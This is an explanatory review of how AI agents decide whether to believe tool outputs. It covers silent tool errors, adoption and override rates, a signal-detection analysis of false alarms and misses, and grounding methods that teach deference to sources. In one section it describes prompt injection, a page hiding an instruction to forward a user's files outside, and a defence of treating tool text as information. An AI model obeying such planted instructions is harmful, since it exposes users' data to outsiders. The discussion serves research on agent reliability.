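# Faithfulness and skepticism toward tool outputs in AI agents

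## Two ways to go wrong with a tool output

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps and calls tools, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a second model. A tool output is whatever a tool call returns to the model, and the agent has to decide whether to rely on it. Usually it should, because developers provide tools for things models do poorly without them, such as arithmetic and questions about recent events. But tools also fail, sometimes without any sign of failure, and an agent that passes on every output will pass on the errors too.

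*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) asked models to compute (2 + 3) × 5 and showed them a calculator's result along with the question. A working calculator returns 25, but a broken one may return 21 in the same format and with no error message. A model that simply copies the result will be right or wrong depending on whether the calculator works.

### Models, tools and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. The model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, and researchers call whatever it can answer from those weights alone its parametric knowledge. This knowledge has gaps and stops where the training data ends. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 recent models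 300 calculations to do without a tool, from addition to logarithms. The models got 85.3% right on average, which is good for a program that predicts text but well below the accuracy of a calculator.

A model can call a tool to get information it lacks. It writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a calculator and an expression. Software around the model runs the request and adds the result, as text, to what the model reads next, with no guarantee that the result is true.

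Much of the research on trust in outside information began with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a simpler arrangement than an agent. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) describes RAG as a retriever, which finds documents relevant to the question, and a generator, the language model that writes an answer from them. In basic RAG the model takes whatever the retriever supplies, whereas an agent chooses its own searches and can search again if it doubts the results.

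*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for online shopping agents, formally defines the agent's loop. At each step the agent reads the task history, then either reasons, calls a tool or stops. If it calls a tool, the software adds the call and its output to the history, whether or not the output is correct. A wrong value from the third step is therefore part of the evidence at the fourth, and the agent may pass it to another tool.

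Some failures are easy to spot. If a model sends a calculator "15 x 58", with a letter where the multiplication sign should be, it gets an error message and can correct the request. A silent error, as Zhang and colleagues define it, carries no failure signal. The output is plausible and has the expected format, but it differs from the correct result in a way that matters for the task. In their example, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. A profiling tool used to return "local sports" for this user, but after an update it returns "blockchain", which is a valid label. In a data analysis example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), an agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns a believable amount attached to the wrong store, while the source table still holds the correct pair.

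That definition covers only errors that matter for the task. Sun and colleagues write the actual output as o and the correct one as o*, and call an error critical only when the distance between them, d(o, o*), exceeds a threshold ε beyond which the result of the task gets worse. A household robot that has to fetch a tomato will fail if its object detector labels the tomato an apple. If the detector instead mislabels a loaf of bread on the same counter, the task is unaffected, and the agent would waste time by disputing the label.

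Some tools fail silently more often than others. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that a code interpreter reports syntax errors and crashes. A program with a logical mistake still runs and prints a wrong number, but a web search nearly always returns something, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant. This matters because agents rely heavily on error messages. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models and found that the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure somewhat overstates how well the agents detected faults, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, although some of those trials contained genuine errors produced by the test environment.

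### Four cases, two errors

A tool output is right or wrong, and the model accepts it or rejects it. To accept an output, or believe it, means here only that the model builds its answer on the content; nobody needs to settle what a model believes in any deeper sense. With the calculator, the combinations look like this:

| | The calculator returns 25 (right) | The calculator returns 21 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
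| **The model accepts** | It answers 25 | It adopts a wrong output and answers 21 |
| **The model rejects** | It raises a false alarm and discards a correct result | It catches the error, and still needs an answer |

Two of the four cells are errors. The model can adopt a wrong output, which is the error most people worry about, or it can treat a correct output as wrong, which is a false alarm. False alarms do harm on problems the model gets wrong by itself, where it most needs the tool. They may look harmless in an example like five times five because any current model can do that multiplication without help.

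*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that ignored a correct tool output. The model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The squared distance is x² + (½x² − 9)², which is smallest when x² = 16, so the answer is 16 + 1 = 17. The model wrote code that returned 17, but it had meanwhile reasoned its way to 18, and it answered 18. Xu and colleagues call this "Tool Ignored". They tested four openly available mathematics models on four sets of problems, and for every combination of model and problem set, at least 15% of the wrong answers were of this kind. These models were built to use code in their reasoning, so access to a tool and practice with it had not been enough to make them use what it returned.

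A fixed rule can abolish either error, at the price of the other. Suppose a model always accepts. It never raises a false alarm, and it adopts every 21 that the broken calculator produces. Suppose it always rejects. It never adopts a wrong output, and it throws away every correct 25. In one of their tests Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject, and balanced 300 wrong calculator results with 300 right ones. On that set the always-accepting model makes 300 errors and the always-rejecting model makes 300 errors, so they tie at 50%, and neither has had to look at a single result. (The tie depends on the even split. With a calculator that errs once in a thousand calls, always accepting is right 99.9% of the time.)

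For this reason a single score is a poor measure of how well an agent handles its tools. Researchers met the same problem long ago when studying how people use automation in cockpits and clinics. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which applies that work to lawyers who use AI, measures appropriate reliance by two rates, how often a person accepts correct output and how often a person catches incorrect output. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who rejects everything scores the reverse. A test made up entirely of corrupted outputs measures only the second rate, so an agent that distrusts everything would get full marks on it. An agent can also raise its catch rate by becoming more suspicious of all outputs, without getting better at telling 21 from 25.

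Skepticism here means readiness to discount, check or reject a tool output, and it has to show in what the agent does, not just in hedged wording. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning that two Qwen models wrote before giving final answers that used a corrupted result from a code interpreter. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs for one model and 96.0% for the other, and it contained the correct value in well over half.

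A model that rejects the tool's output of 21 also needs a fallback. It can do the arithmetic itself, use another source, or say plainly that it has no reliable answer. If it does the arithmetic and makes a mistake, its answer is still wrong even though it was right to reject 21.

### A faithful answer can be false

Faithfulness, which developers also call grounding, means giving an answer that matches the supplied context or tool output. A model that reads 21 and answers 21 is faithful, even if 21 is wrong. Factual accuracy means that the answer is true. It is easy to use one word for both because a faithful answer is also accurate when the source is right.

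Ming and colleagues built a test in which the answer faithful to the source is false. They took school science questions and had a language model write multi-paragraph passages with made-up evidence for a false answer, for example that wood is magnetic or that water freezes at 100 degrees Celsius. The model under test had to answer using only the information in the passage, and the scoring counted the passage's answer as correct, so a model that relied on its own knowledge and answered that wood is not magnetic was marked wrong.

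*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) makes the same distinction, using a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. When asked where the Games were held according to the document, a model answers "Paris". The answer is true, but *HalluLens* classes it as a hallucination because it contradicts the source. In the paper's opposite example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is out of date and therefore false, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

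If the question asks where the Games were held "according to the document," then "Mars" is the right answer. That answer becomes a problem when the user wants to know where the Games were actually held and the document is just a search result. Bang and colleagues leave it to whoever builds the system to decide whether following the instruction or getting the facts right matters more.

Researchers on automatic summarization had this argument before there were agents. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained content that the article did not support. When systems added material from outside the article, the addition was false over 90% of the time. But one system, summarizing a story about the London mayoral election, correctly added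 the year 2016, which the story did not mention. Maynez and colleagues argued for tolerating true additions that improved the summary, and noted that their field had no agreed view.

Later tests of grounding have tended to be stricter. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a grounding test that instructs the model to respond using only the given document. This is the right rule for summarizing a contract, because the user wants to know what is in the contract, including any mistakes. But if a user asks an agent for (2 + 3) × 5 and its calculator wrongly returns 21, the same rule would make 21 the correct response, even though the user wants the actual answer, 25.

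### Believing and obeying

A tool output can also contain instructions. Suppose an agent searches for a company's revenue and finds a page with a false figure and a hidden instruction to forward the user's files to an outside address. If the agent reports the figure, it has believed something false, and if it forwards the files, it has obeyed someone without the authority to instruct it. Security researchers call this kind of planted instruction prompt injection.

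The two problems overlap when an attacker plants the false figure, but they call for different defences. An agent can defend against hidden orders by always treating text from a tool as information, never as a command. This rule gives no protection against the calculator's 21, which contains no command. Checking for wrong numbers, in turn, would not stop an agent from carrying out a hidden order on a page where all the numbers were right. Faithfulness and skepticism, in the senses above, concern belief. The experiments by Yang and colleagues test belief because they changed only the part of each tool output that bore on the answer.

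### Counting how often agents adopt errors

Yang and colleagues corrupted normal outputs from a search engine, a code interpreter and a second model that summarized documents. For example, they rewrote search results so that Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, appeared as the current one. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer contains the corrupted content, counting only cases where that content appeared in a tool output. This restriction is sensible because an agent that picks its own searches may never come across the corrupted content.

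A high adoption rate does not by itself prove that an agent trusts its tools too much, because tools exist to supply what the model lacks. Suppose a model's training ended while Scholz was German chancellor. Asked who holds the office today, it runs a search and finds another name. The model should follow the result even though it contradicts its parametric knowledge. If someone has corrupted the result and the new name is false, the model still has the same stale memory and an equally plausible page, so it has little reason to act differently. Adopting the false name still counts toward the adoption rate just as much as a blunder would. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that adoption was lowest for facts that never change and highest for those that change fast.

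They therefore also report an override rate, which is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without a tool in at least two of three independent attempts. For instance, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading corrupted search results. The models knew the answer, and it has not changed since 1957, so neither missing nor outdated knowledge explains the error. For search, the average adoption rate is 68.0% and the average override rate is 56.4%, so missing knowledge accounts for only a modest part of what the agents adopted.

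The override rate is the better evidence of over-trust, though it is not conclusive for every item. A model that is right in two attempts out of three has the correct answer, in a sense, but may be unable to tell which of its answers are right. Over many questions, it does better by following a tool that is right 99 times in 100, even though it will then give up some correct answers when the tool is wrong.

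## When believing the tool is the better choice

Suppose an agent has worked out an answer and a tool then returns a different one, so at least one of them is wrong. Let r be the probability that the tool is right on this kind of question, and q the probability that the model is right when it answers alone. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a question the tool gets wrong is no harder or easier than usual for the model.

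The tool is right and the model wrong with probability r(1 − q). The reverse happens with probability q(1 − r). The agent therefore does better by believing the tool if

r(1 − q) > q(1 − r).

Expanding both sides and cancelling the −rq terms leaves r > q. An agent with no other evidence should believe whichever source is right more often.

Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and both answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 891, only the tool is right on 99, only the model is right on 9, and both are wrong on 1. If their wrong answers to that last question differ, they disagree on 109 questions, and the tool is right on 99 of those. A disagreement therefore lowers the tool's chance of being right from 99% to about 91%, and the model's from 90% to about 8%.

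An agent that always follows this tool gives up nine correct answers, and its override rate is 100%, the worst possible. But it gets 990 questions right, compared with 900 for an agent that always uses its own answers.

The comparison should use the values of r and q for the specific question, because averages can mislead. Yang and colleagues found that their models answered 54.7% of the search questions correctly without a tool, so even a search engine that is right two times in three would be more accurate on average. But on the Laika question, which all the models could answer, q may be as high as 0.999. If r is 0.99, the model is then ten times as likely as the tool to be right when they disagree. The value of r can also fall to almost zero for a single output, even from a normally reliable search engine. In the same experiments, for example, some of the corrupted search results gave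 "11" as the name of the German chancellor.

The agent doesn't know q, so it has to estimate it. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a rule that is close to comparing r with q. The model first answers without seeing the outside text. Its confidence is the probability it assigned to that answer, or the share of repeated attempts that agree. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the model keeps its own answer. Otherwise, it takes the answer from the text. The tests presented each question once with a correct text and once with a false one, so r was one half, which matches the threshold of 0.5 they suggest when there is no data for tuning it.

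### Unequal costs and shared errors

Accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one are equally bad in a quiz, because both lead to a wrong answer, but outside a quiz one mistake is often worse than the other. Suppose an agent is about to delete some files, and a tool reports that a backup exists, but the agent has reason to think there is none. If the agent accepts the report and it is false, the files are lost, whereas rejecting a true report only wastes a few minutes on a second backup.

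Write L_A for the loss from adopting a wrong output and L_F for the loss from a false alarm. Believing the tool is now the better choice only if

r(1 − q) / q(1 − r) > L_A / L_F.

With r = 0.99 and q = 0.9 the left side is 11. The agent should therefore reject the report if losing the files is more than eleven times as bad as making an unnecessary backup, which it surely is, even though the tool is probably right. (Often the agent can also look for itself, at the price of another call.)

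The assumption that the tool and the model err independently is harder to defend than the assumption that their errors are equally harmful. A code interpreter runs a program that the agent wrote, so if the agent misread the problem, its program and its mental arithmetic will contain the same mistake. Even without independence, the agent should still side with the more reliable source if errors are equally harmful. Let b be the probability that the tool and the model are both right. Then only the tool is right with probability r − b, and only the model is right with probability q − b. The difference is r − q for any value of b.

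Agreement between the tool and the model means little when they share the same errors. In the example with independent errors, both were wrong on only 1 question in 1,000, so an answer they agreed on was almost certainly right. Now suppose the model makes the same mistake on each of the 10 questions that the tool gets wrong. They agree on 900 correct answers and 10 false ones, an error rate of 1.1%. The tool alone is wrong 1% of the time, so the model's agreement adds no reason to trust the tool's answer.

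### Sensitivity and criterion

An agent usually has more information than two averages, because some outputs look more suspicious than others. A negative sum of positive numbers looks very suspicious, while a sum that is off by 3% hardly does. Signal detection theory describes decisions based on this kind of graded evidence.

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and misses with a commuter who looks out the window each morning, drives if it looks like rain, and cycles otherwise. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm, and cycling into the rain is a miss. Because it can stay dry on a grey morning or rain after a bright one, no way of reading the sky avoids both mistakes every time. A commuter who hates getting wet can drive whenever there is a cloud, but will then drive on many dry days.

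For an agent, the signal is a wrong output and the response is to reject it. Wrong outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The agent rejects everything above some cutoff. In the standard vocabulary, which *Beyond detection rate* sets out for research on human attention, a rejected wrong output is a hit and an accepted wrong output is a miss. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the agent rejects, and F the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, two numbers describe the agent completely. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give them as

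d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between those centers. An agent with a positive c rejects something only when it is very suspicious, while an agent with a negative c rejects readily.

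| Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | +1 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 0 | 93% | 7% |

As long as d′ stays at 2, lowering the cutoff catches more errors but also rejects more good outputs, and raising it does the reverse. The last row is the only one where both columns improve, because the agent has become better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

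### What language models do

Several studies from 2026 apply this split to language models. Most of them concern decisions other than whether to believe a tool, but they address the same problem, which is that one accuracy figure can hide opposite faults. Dong and colleagues give an example from When2Call, a benchmark in which a model should call a tool in some cases and not in others. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, have nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. Both distinguish the two kinds of example about equally well, so Gemma needs to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

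To compare models on a common scale, the same researchers wrote 1,880 questions about whether a tool would help in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. They used a fixed formula to compute how much the tool would help, then fit a curve relating each model's rate of "yes" answers to that value. The steepness of the curve measures sensitivity, and the point where it crosses one half measures the criterion. Across 44 open models, sensitivity mostly rose with size within a model family. The criterion did not depend on size in any simple way. For example, two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of the neutral point, one biased toward "no" and the other toward "yes".

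Dong and colleagues then tried to change both the criterion and the sensitivity. To shift the criterion, they pushed a model toward acting by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, then trained an unmodified copy to imitate the pushed one. The criterion of Qwen3-8B moved from +2.33, which is very reluctant, to −2.11, while its sensitivity did not change significantly. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 60% to 64%. Training the same model on the correct answers roughly doubled its sensitivity, from 0.47 to 1.09, and raised accuracy to 78%. This gain did not carry over from the physical questions to other benchmarks, which suggests that one set of examples may not be enough to teach general discernment. The shift in criterion did carry over, but it raised accuracy where a model had started out too reluctant and mostly lowered it, or made no clear difference, where the model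 was already eager.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the problem of tool outputs, in which five models checked another model's recommendations. In one task, a user wants a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The recommended restaurant either meets all three requirements or fails exactly one, and when it fails, the displayed reviews always include the one that reveals the failure. The researchers varied the explanation of how the recommendation was made, from none at all to a step-by-step report claiming that each requirement had been verified.

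A confident report made some checkers more suspicious. When the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, the checkers rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no report and 60% with the longest one. They caught about 99% of flawed recommendations with no report and practically all of them with the longest. Their sensitivity stayed about level, at 2.4 and 2.7, while the response criterion c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, meaning they became more inclined to reject. This lowered their accuracy from 80% to 70%, which on its own could be mistaken for a decline in their ability to tell flawed recommendations from correct ones.

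The effect varied widely between models. One Qwen model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while the rates for the two Claude Opus models rose by only about ten points, too little to distinguish from chance. In about 60% of the false alarms, the stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews eliminated that complaint and cut the odds of a false rejection by about two thirds. The finding that sensitivity held up calls for some caution, because d′ is hard to estimate when the hit rate is close to 100%. The errors were also easy to catch because the evidence against them was always in view, and the result might have been different if they had been buried.

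*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) found a similar pattern when models had to decide whether a user's preferences applied to a request. When models also had to write the answer, they generally had more hits and more false alarms. The rise in both suggests a shift in criterion, since a loss of sensitivity would tend to lower hits.

Sensitivity can also get worse. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training lowered sensitivity (d′) by 0.34 on average. For some models d′ was below zero. On newspaper texts the assistant version of Qwen3-8B scored −1.01, so it found the human texts more AI-like than the AI texts. A shift in criterion can't produce or repair a negative d′, because it treats all texts alike. Simple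 classifiers that read the models' internal states separated the newspaper texts well, with a median d′ of 2.66, which shows that the models had the information to tell the texts apart.

The criterion and sensitivity can't always be separated cleanly, although these results make the criterion look easy to move and sensitivity hard to improve. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, put factual questions to three small open models and measured how well the probability of an answer separated right answers from wrong ones. A prompt that asked for conservative answers barely moved the criterion and slightly reduced sensitivity, by 0.11 to 0.25. The bell curve for right answers was also wider than the one for wrong answers, so the simple formula for d′ is only approximate, and a shift in the criterion can look like a change in sensitivity. The study also bears on estimates of q, because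 in most of his conditions the models' own wrong answers had a higher probability than correct answers that Cacioli supplied. Answer probability partly measures how naturally a phrase comes to the model, so it is a flawed guide to whether the model is right.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a tool is wrong 1% of the time, and an agent catches 80% of the wrong outputs but also rejects 10% of the correct ones. That is respectable performance, with a d′ of about 2.1. Out of 1,000 outputs, 10 are wrong and the agent catches 8 of them. The other 990 are correct and the agent rejects 99 of them. Of its 107 rejections, 8 are justified, or about 7%.

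The same agent would look excellent in a test where half the outputs are wrong, because 89% of its alarms would be justified. The difference comes entirely from the higher share of wrong outputs, since the agent's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

The false alarms can introduce more errors than the agent fixes. Suppose the agent redoes every rejected item itself and is right 90% of the time, regardless of whether the tool was. It fixes about 7 of the 8 errors it caught but gets about 10 of the 99 correct outputs it rejected wrong. It finishes with 987 right answers, compared with 990 if it had believed every output.

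So the agent's cutoff is in the wrong place. For a given sensitivity there is one best criterion, which *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives as c = ln β / d′. Applied to tool outputs,

β = (share of outputs that are correct / share that are wrong) × (L_F / L_A).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, β is 99 and the best criterion is about 2.2, far above the agent's 0.2. With a criterion of 2.2, the agent would reject fewer than 1 in 1,000 correct outputs but catch only about 14% of the wrong ones. With a tool this good and a d′ of 2.1, the best policy is close to believing every output. If adopting a wrong output is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors cancel, β is 1, and the best criterion is the midpoint.

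The harm from each kind of error therefore has to be considered together with error rates. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, longer reports prevented a few misses but added many false alarms. Assuming that half the recommendations were flawed, the researchers calculated that the longer reports would be worthwhile only if a miss did about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. If 1% were flawed, the same calculation shows that a miss would have to do about 1,500 times as much harm.

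An ideal agent would adjust its cutoff when it learned how often a source is wrong. Laubrock tested something similar by telling models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% raises the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, and an ideal judge's odds that a text came from an AI should rise by the same factor. The raw models moved less than that, and most of the assistant versions moved more. Yang and colleagues found a worse failure with search results. The adoption rate was 71.5% when a result was labeled 0.10 reliable, though almost any model should prefer its own answer to a source that is right one time in ten. The rate was only slightly higher, 73.7%, when the label was 0.95.

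Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, call it misuse when an operator relies on unreliable automation and disuse when an operator neglects automation that works. Chen and colleagues, reviewing this literature, report that decision aids can shift an operator's bias without changing sensitivity, and that explanations can make people more confident and more reliant without improving their decisions. False alarms also erode trust. If the agent above passed its 107 alarms on to a user, 99 would be false. The user might understandably learn to ignore them all, but this would be disuse, because the user would miss the 8 real ones. It is unclear how far these findings apply to models. Chen and colleagues did not test human checkers on their tasks and treat the parallel as conceptual.

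### Situated faithfulness

Huang and colleagues proposed a score that rewards belief and doubt together. They call the goal situated faithfulness: a model should give the correct answer whether the text it receives is correct or not. They test each question with a correct text and with a false one, and average the two accuracies:

SF = (accuracy with correct texts + accuracy with false texts) / 2.

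A model that always believes the text gets an SF of about 50%. A model that ignores the text scores its closed-book accuracy, q, on both halves, so its SF is also q.

A model with gaps in its knowledge can't score 100%, because the score is the mean of its accuracy with correct texts and its accuracy with false ones. Accuracy can reach 100% with correct texts, but a false text can't teach the model the right answer, so accuracy with false texts is at most q, the fraction of questions the model answers correctly unaided. The score is therefore at most (1 + q)/2. A model that answers 60% of the questions unaided can't score above 80%, so its shortfall from 100% is partly due to ignorance.

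The bound is only approximate in practice. On one of the six datasets, GPT-4o mini answered 20.0% of the questions correctly without text, and 25.3% with false texts and a warning that the text might be wrong. A false text may occasionally help the model recall the answer or rule something out. The overall score still stayed below the ceiling.

The models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2024 fell far short of situated faithfulness (SF) when they simply received the text with the question. GPT-4o correctly answered 90.7% of one set of trivia questions by itself, but only 23.3% when given false texts. Its average SF over the six datasets was 53.9%, against a ceiling of about 85%. The confidence-threshold rule raised that average to 74.3%, which indicates that GPT-4o could estimate what it knew well enough to improve its answers, but was not using that estimate without the rule. Huang and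 colleagues then trained a smaller model to improve its SF. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models newer than GPT-4o still gave up many answers they knew.

SF weights correct and false texts equally, as if the source were wrong half the time. For a source with reliability r, expected accuracy is r × (accuracy with correct texts) + (1 − r) × (accuracy with false texts), so changing r can reverse a ranking. On questions drawn from Reddit posts, GPT-4o mini scored 96.0% with correct texts and 12.5% with false ones when it simply read them, and 82.3% and 79.5% under the threshold rule. The threshold rule therefore has the higher SF, 80.9% to 54.3%. If only 1% of the texts were false, simply reading them would be more accurate, by about 95% to 82%, and the threshold rule would do better only if more than about 17% were false. A threshold fit for a more reliable source would narrow the gap in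 the 1% case, since comparing r with q would then lead the model to keep its own answer only when its confidence exceeded 0.99.

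## How training for grounding teaches deference

To compare r with q, a model has to estimate how reliable a source is and how reliable its own memory is. Most grounding methods have the simpler aim of making the model answer from the text in front of it. Developers can do this by training the model, changing how it picks its words, or just instructing it. In the four common methods described below, the model does well by agreeing with the text, whether or not the text is true.

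### Why developers want grounding

A model's parametric knowledge goes out of date. *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) adds that it may also contain misinformation and biases, and presents retrieval as one remedy. Its experiments suggest why developers wanted more than retrieval alone. Models updated static facts more easily than facts that change over time or that people dispute, although a changed fact is a common reason to look something up. (Yang and colleagues later found the opposite in agents, which adopted false claims about fast-changing facts most often.)

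Retrieval can also supply facts that were never in the training data, such as a company's internal documents, without retraining the model. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives professional and private knowledge as a reason for retrieval. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) lists confident false statements and knowledge that stops updating after training as the two weaknesses that retrieval addresses.

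Grounding also makes an answer traceable. If a model's answer cites clause 4 for a contract's March end date, the user can read clause 4, but an answer from the model's weights gives the user no source to check. Traceability matters most in fields such as medicine, finance and law, where Ming and colleagues warn that ungrounded answers can have severe consequences.

These are good reasons, and they all apply to cases where the source is more reliable than the model's memory (r > q in the earlier notation). A method built for those cases causes problems when it also determines how the model handles a source that is wrong.

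### Fine-tuning on altered passages

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose a developer wants a model to prefer a passage to its own memory. Ordinary examples teach this poorly because if the passage says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model can answer correctly from memory. The developer therefore changes the passage to say Sydney and makes "Sydney" the target answer, so the model must use the passage to get it right. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues cite KAFT, a 2023 method that fine-tuned small models such as T5 on counterfactual passages.

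For a question x and a passage c that states the answer a(c), standard fine-tuning minimizes

loss = −ln p(a(c) | x, c).

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the passage's answer. Suppose one model always puts 95% on the passage's answer, while a second recognizes false passages and puts only 5% on their answers. On a true passage, both models put 95% on "Canberra" and have a loss of 0.05. On the altered passage, the first model's loss is still 0.05, but the second model's is 3.0. Recognizing false passages only raises the second model's loss, so training will push it to become more like the first.

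In signal detection terms, this training shifts the model's criterion toward acceptance. It also does not reward greater sensitivity, because a model that got better at detecting altered passages would have to ignore the alterations.

A sensible argument for the method is that an altered passage stands in for an update. If Australia had moved its capital to Sydney after the model's training ended, the passage would be true and the model's memory would be out of date. In both cases, the model gets a passage that contradicts its memory, and the target is "Sydney". The formula has no term for whether the capital really moved, so it doesn't account for the target being wrong when the passage was merely altered.

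A developer could add off-topic passages and make the model's own answer the target for those. This would teach the model to check whether a passage is relevant, but not whether a relevant passage is true.

It is hard to say how much this kind of training has shaped today's agents. The companies behind the leading models publish little about their training data, and Zhang, Xiang and colleagues note that fine-tuning for faithfulness takes a lot of computing power and is often hard to transfer to other models.

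### Context-aware decoding

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it gives each candidate token a probability. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, changes these probabilities without any training. The system computes them once with the context and once without it, then favors the tokens that the context made more likely:

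p_CAD(y) ∝ p(y | x, c) × [p(y | x, c) / p(y | x)]^α

Here y is a candidate token, x is the question plus the text written so far, and c is the context. The number α sets the strength of the method, which has no effect when α is zero.

*Trusting Your Evidence* gives the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina had won the World Cup twice. The context lists wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model may still answer "Two". Suppose "Two" and "Three" are the only candidates, and the model gives "Three" a probability of 20% without the context and 40% with it. It still answers "Two". With α = 1, the score for "Three" is 0.4 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.8, and the score for "Two" is 0.6 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.45. Dividing each score by their sum gives "Three" a probability of 64%, so the model answers correctly.

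Now take a newer model that knows about the 2022 win, and give it a page that falsely says Argentina has won only twice. The numbers can be exactly the same with the two answers swapped:

| | Answer in the context | Without context | With context | After context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old memory, true page** | "Three" (right) | 20% | 40% | 64% |
| **Current memory, false page** | "Two" (wrong) | 20% | 40% | 64% |

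In the second row the model would have resisted the false page without help, and the decoding method made it give in.

Even a very confident model can lose its answer this way. Suppose the newer model is 99% sure of "Three", and the false page lowers that only to 90%. The score for "Two" is 0.1 × 0.1/0.01 = 1, and the score for "Three" is 0.9 × 0.9/0.99, or about 0.82, so the model answers "Two". The page cut the odds in favor of "Three" from 99:1 to 9:1, a factor of 11, and the method with α = 1 cuts them by the same factor again. The method responds to how far the context shifted the model's probabilities, and disregards that the model still gave "Three" a 90% probability after reading the page.

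Shi and colleagues tested the method on four model families and report a 14.3% gain in factuality metrics for LLaMA on summarization. They present the method's ability to override a model's prior knowledge as an advantage. It is an advantage in summarization, but the same formula applied to search results will also override correct knowledge.

The method can also lower accuracy when the passage is sound. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues tested it with unaltered passages and found that the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 95.2% to 91.1% on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and from 84% to 81.9% on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps. Tao and Agrawal's *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* addresses a related fault, in which a model drops a correct answer after reading a context that adds nothing. Their system decodes without the context when the context is uninformative. It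 may well treat a false passage on the right subject as informative, because the passage does supply an answer.

### Practice with tools that work

An agent also learns from practice with tools. Developers of training environments have an obvious reason to remove broken tools, which cause failures the model could not have prevented. Sun and colleagues observe that environments built around APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another, filter out malfunctioning APIs in advance. They also find that most methods for recovering from tool errors assume that a correct request will get a correct result and that any error will be explicitly signaled.

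When tool outputs in training are always correct and the reward depends on the final answer, a model loses nothing by accepting every output. Checking them adds steps without improving the answer, and every rejection is a false alarm.

A criterion learned in training can work badly with less reliable tools, as the formula for the best criterion, c = ln β / d′, shows. Suppose a few faults slip through the filter, so that tools in training are wrong once in 1,000 calls. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a model with a d′ of 2 that learns the best criterion for those tools will set it at ln 999 / 2, or about 3.5. If it keeps that criterion when deployed with tools that are wrong one time in ten, it will catch fewer than 1% of the wrong outputs. The best criterion for the new tools is about 1.1, which would catch 46% of wrong outputs and reject about 2% of correct ones. If the filter removes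 every fault, the best policy in training is to accept everything, and the model gets no practice at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

Models behave as this account predicts. When Sun and colleagues gave five models a broken calculator in 2024, accuracy fell to as much as 47% below the models' best accuracy without a tool. The models tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 still did well when the only fault was a flipped sign, which is easy to notice.

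But the experiment didn't vary the training data, so it can't show that filtering was the cause. Models may copy a calculator's result because text in a prompt is usually there for a reason. A direct test would train two copies of one model, leaving the faulty tools in for only one, and compare how they handle new faults.

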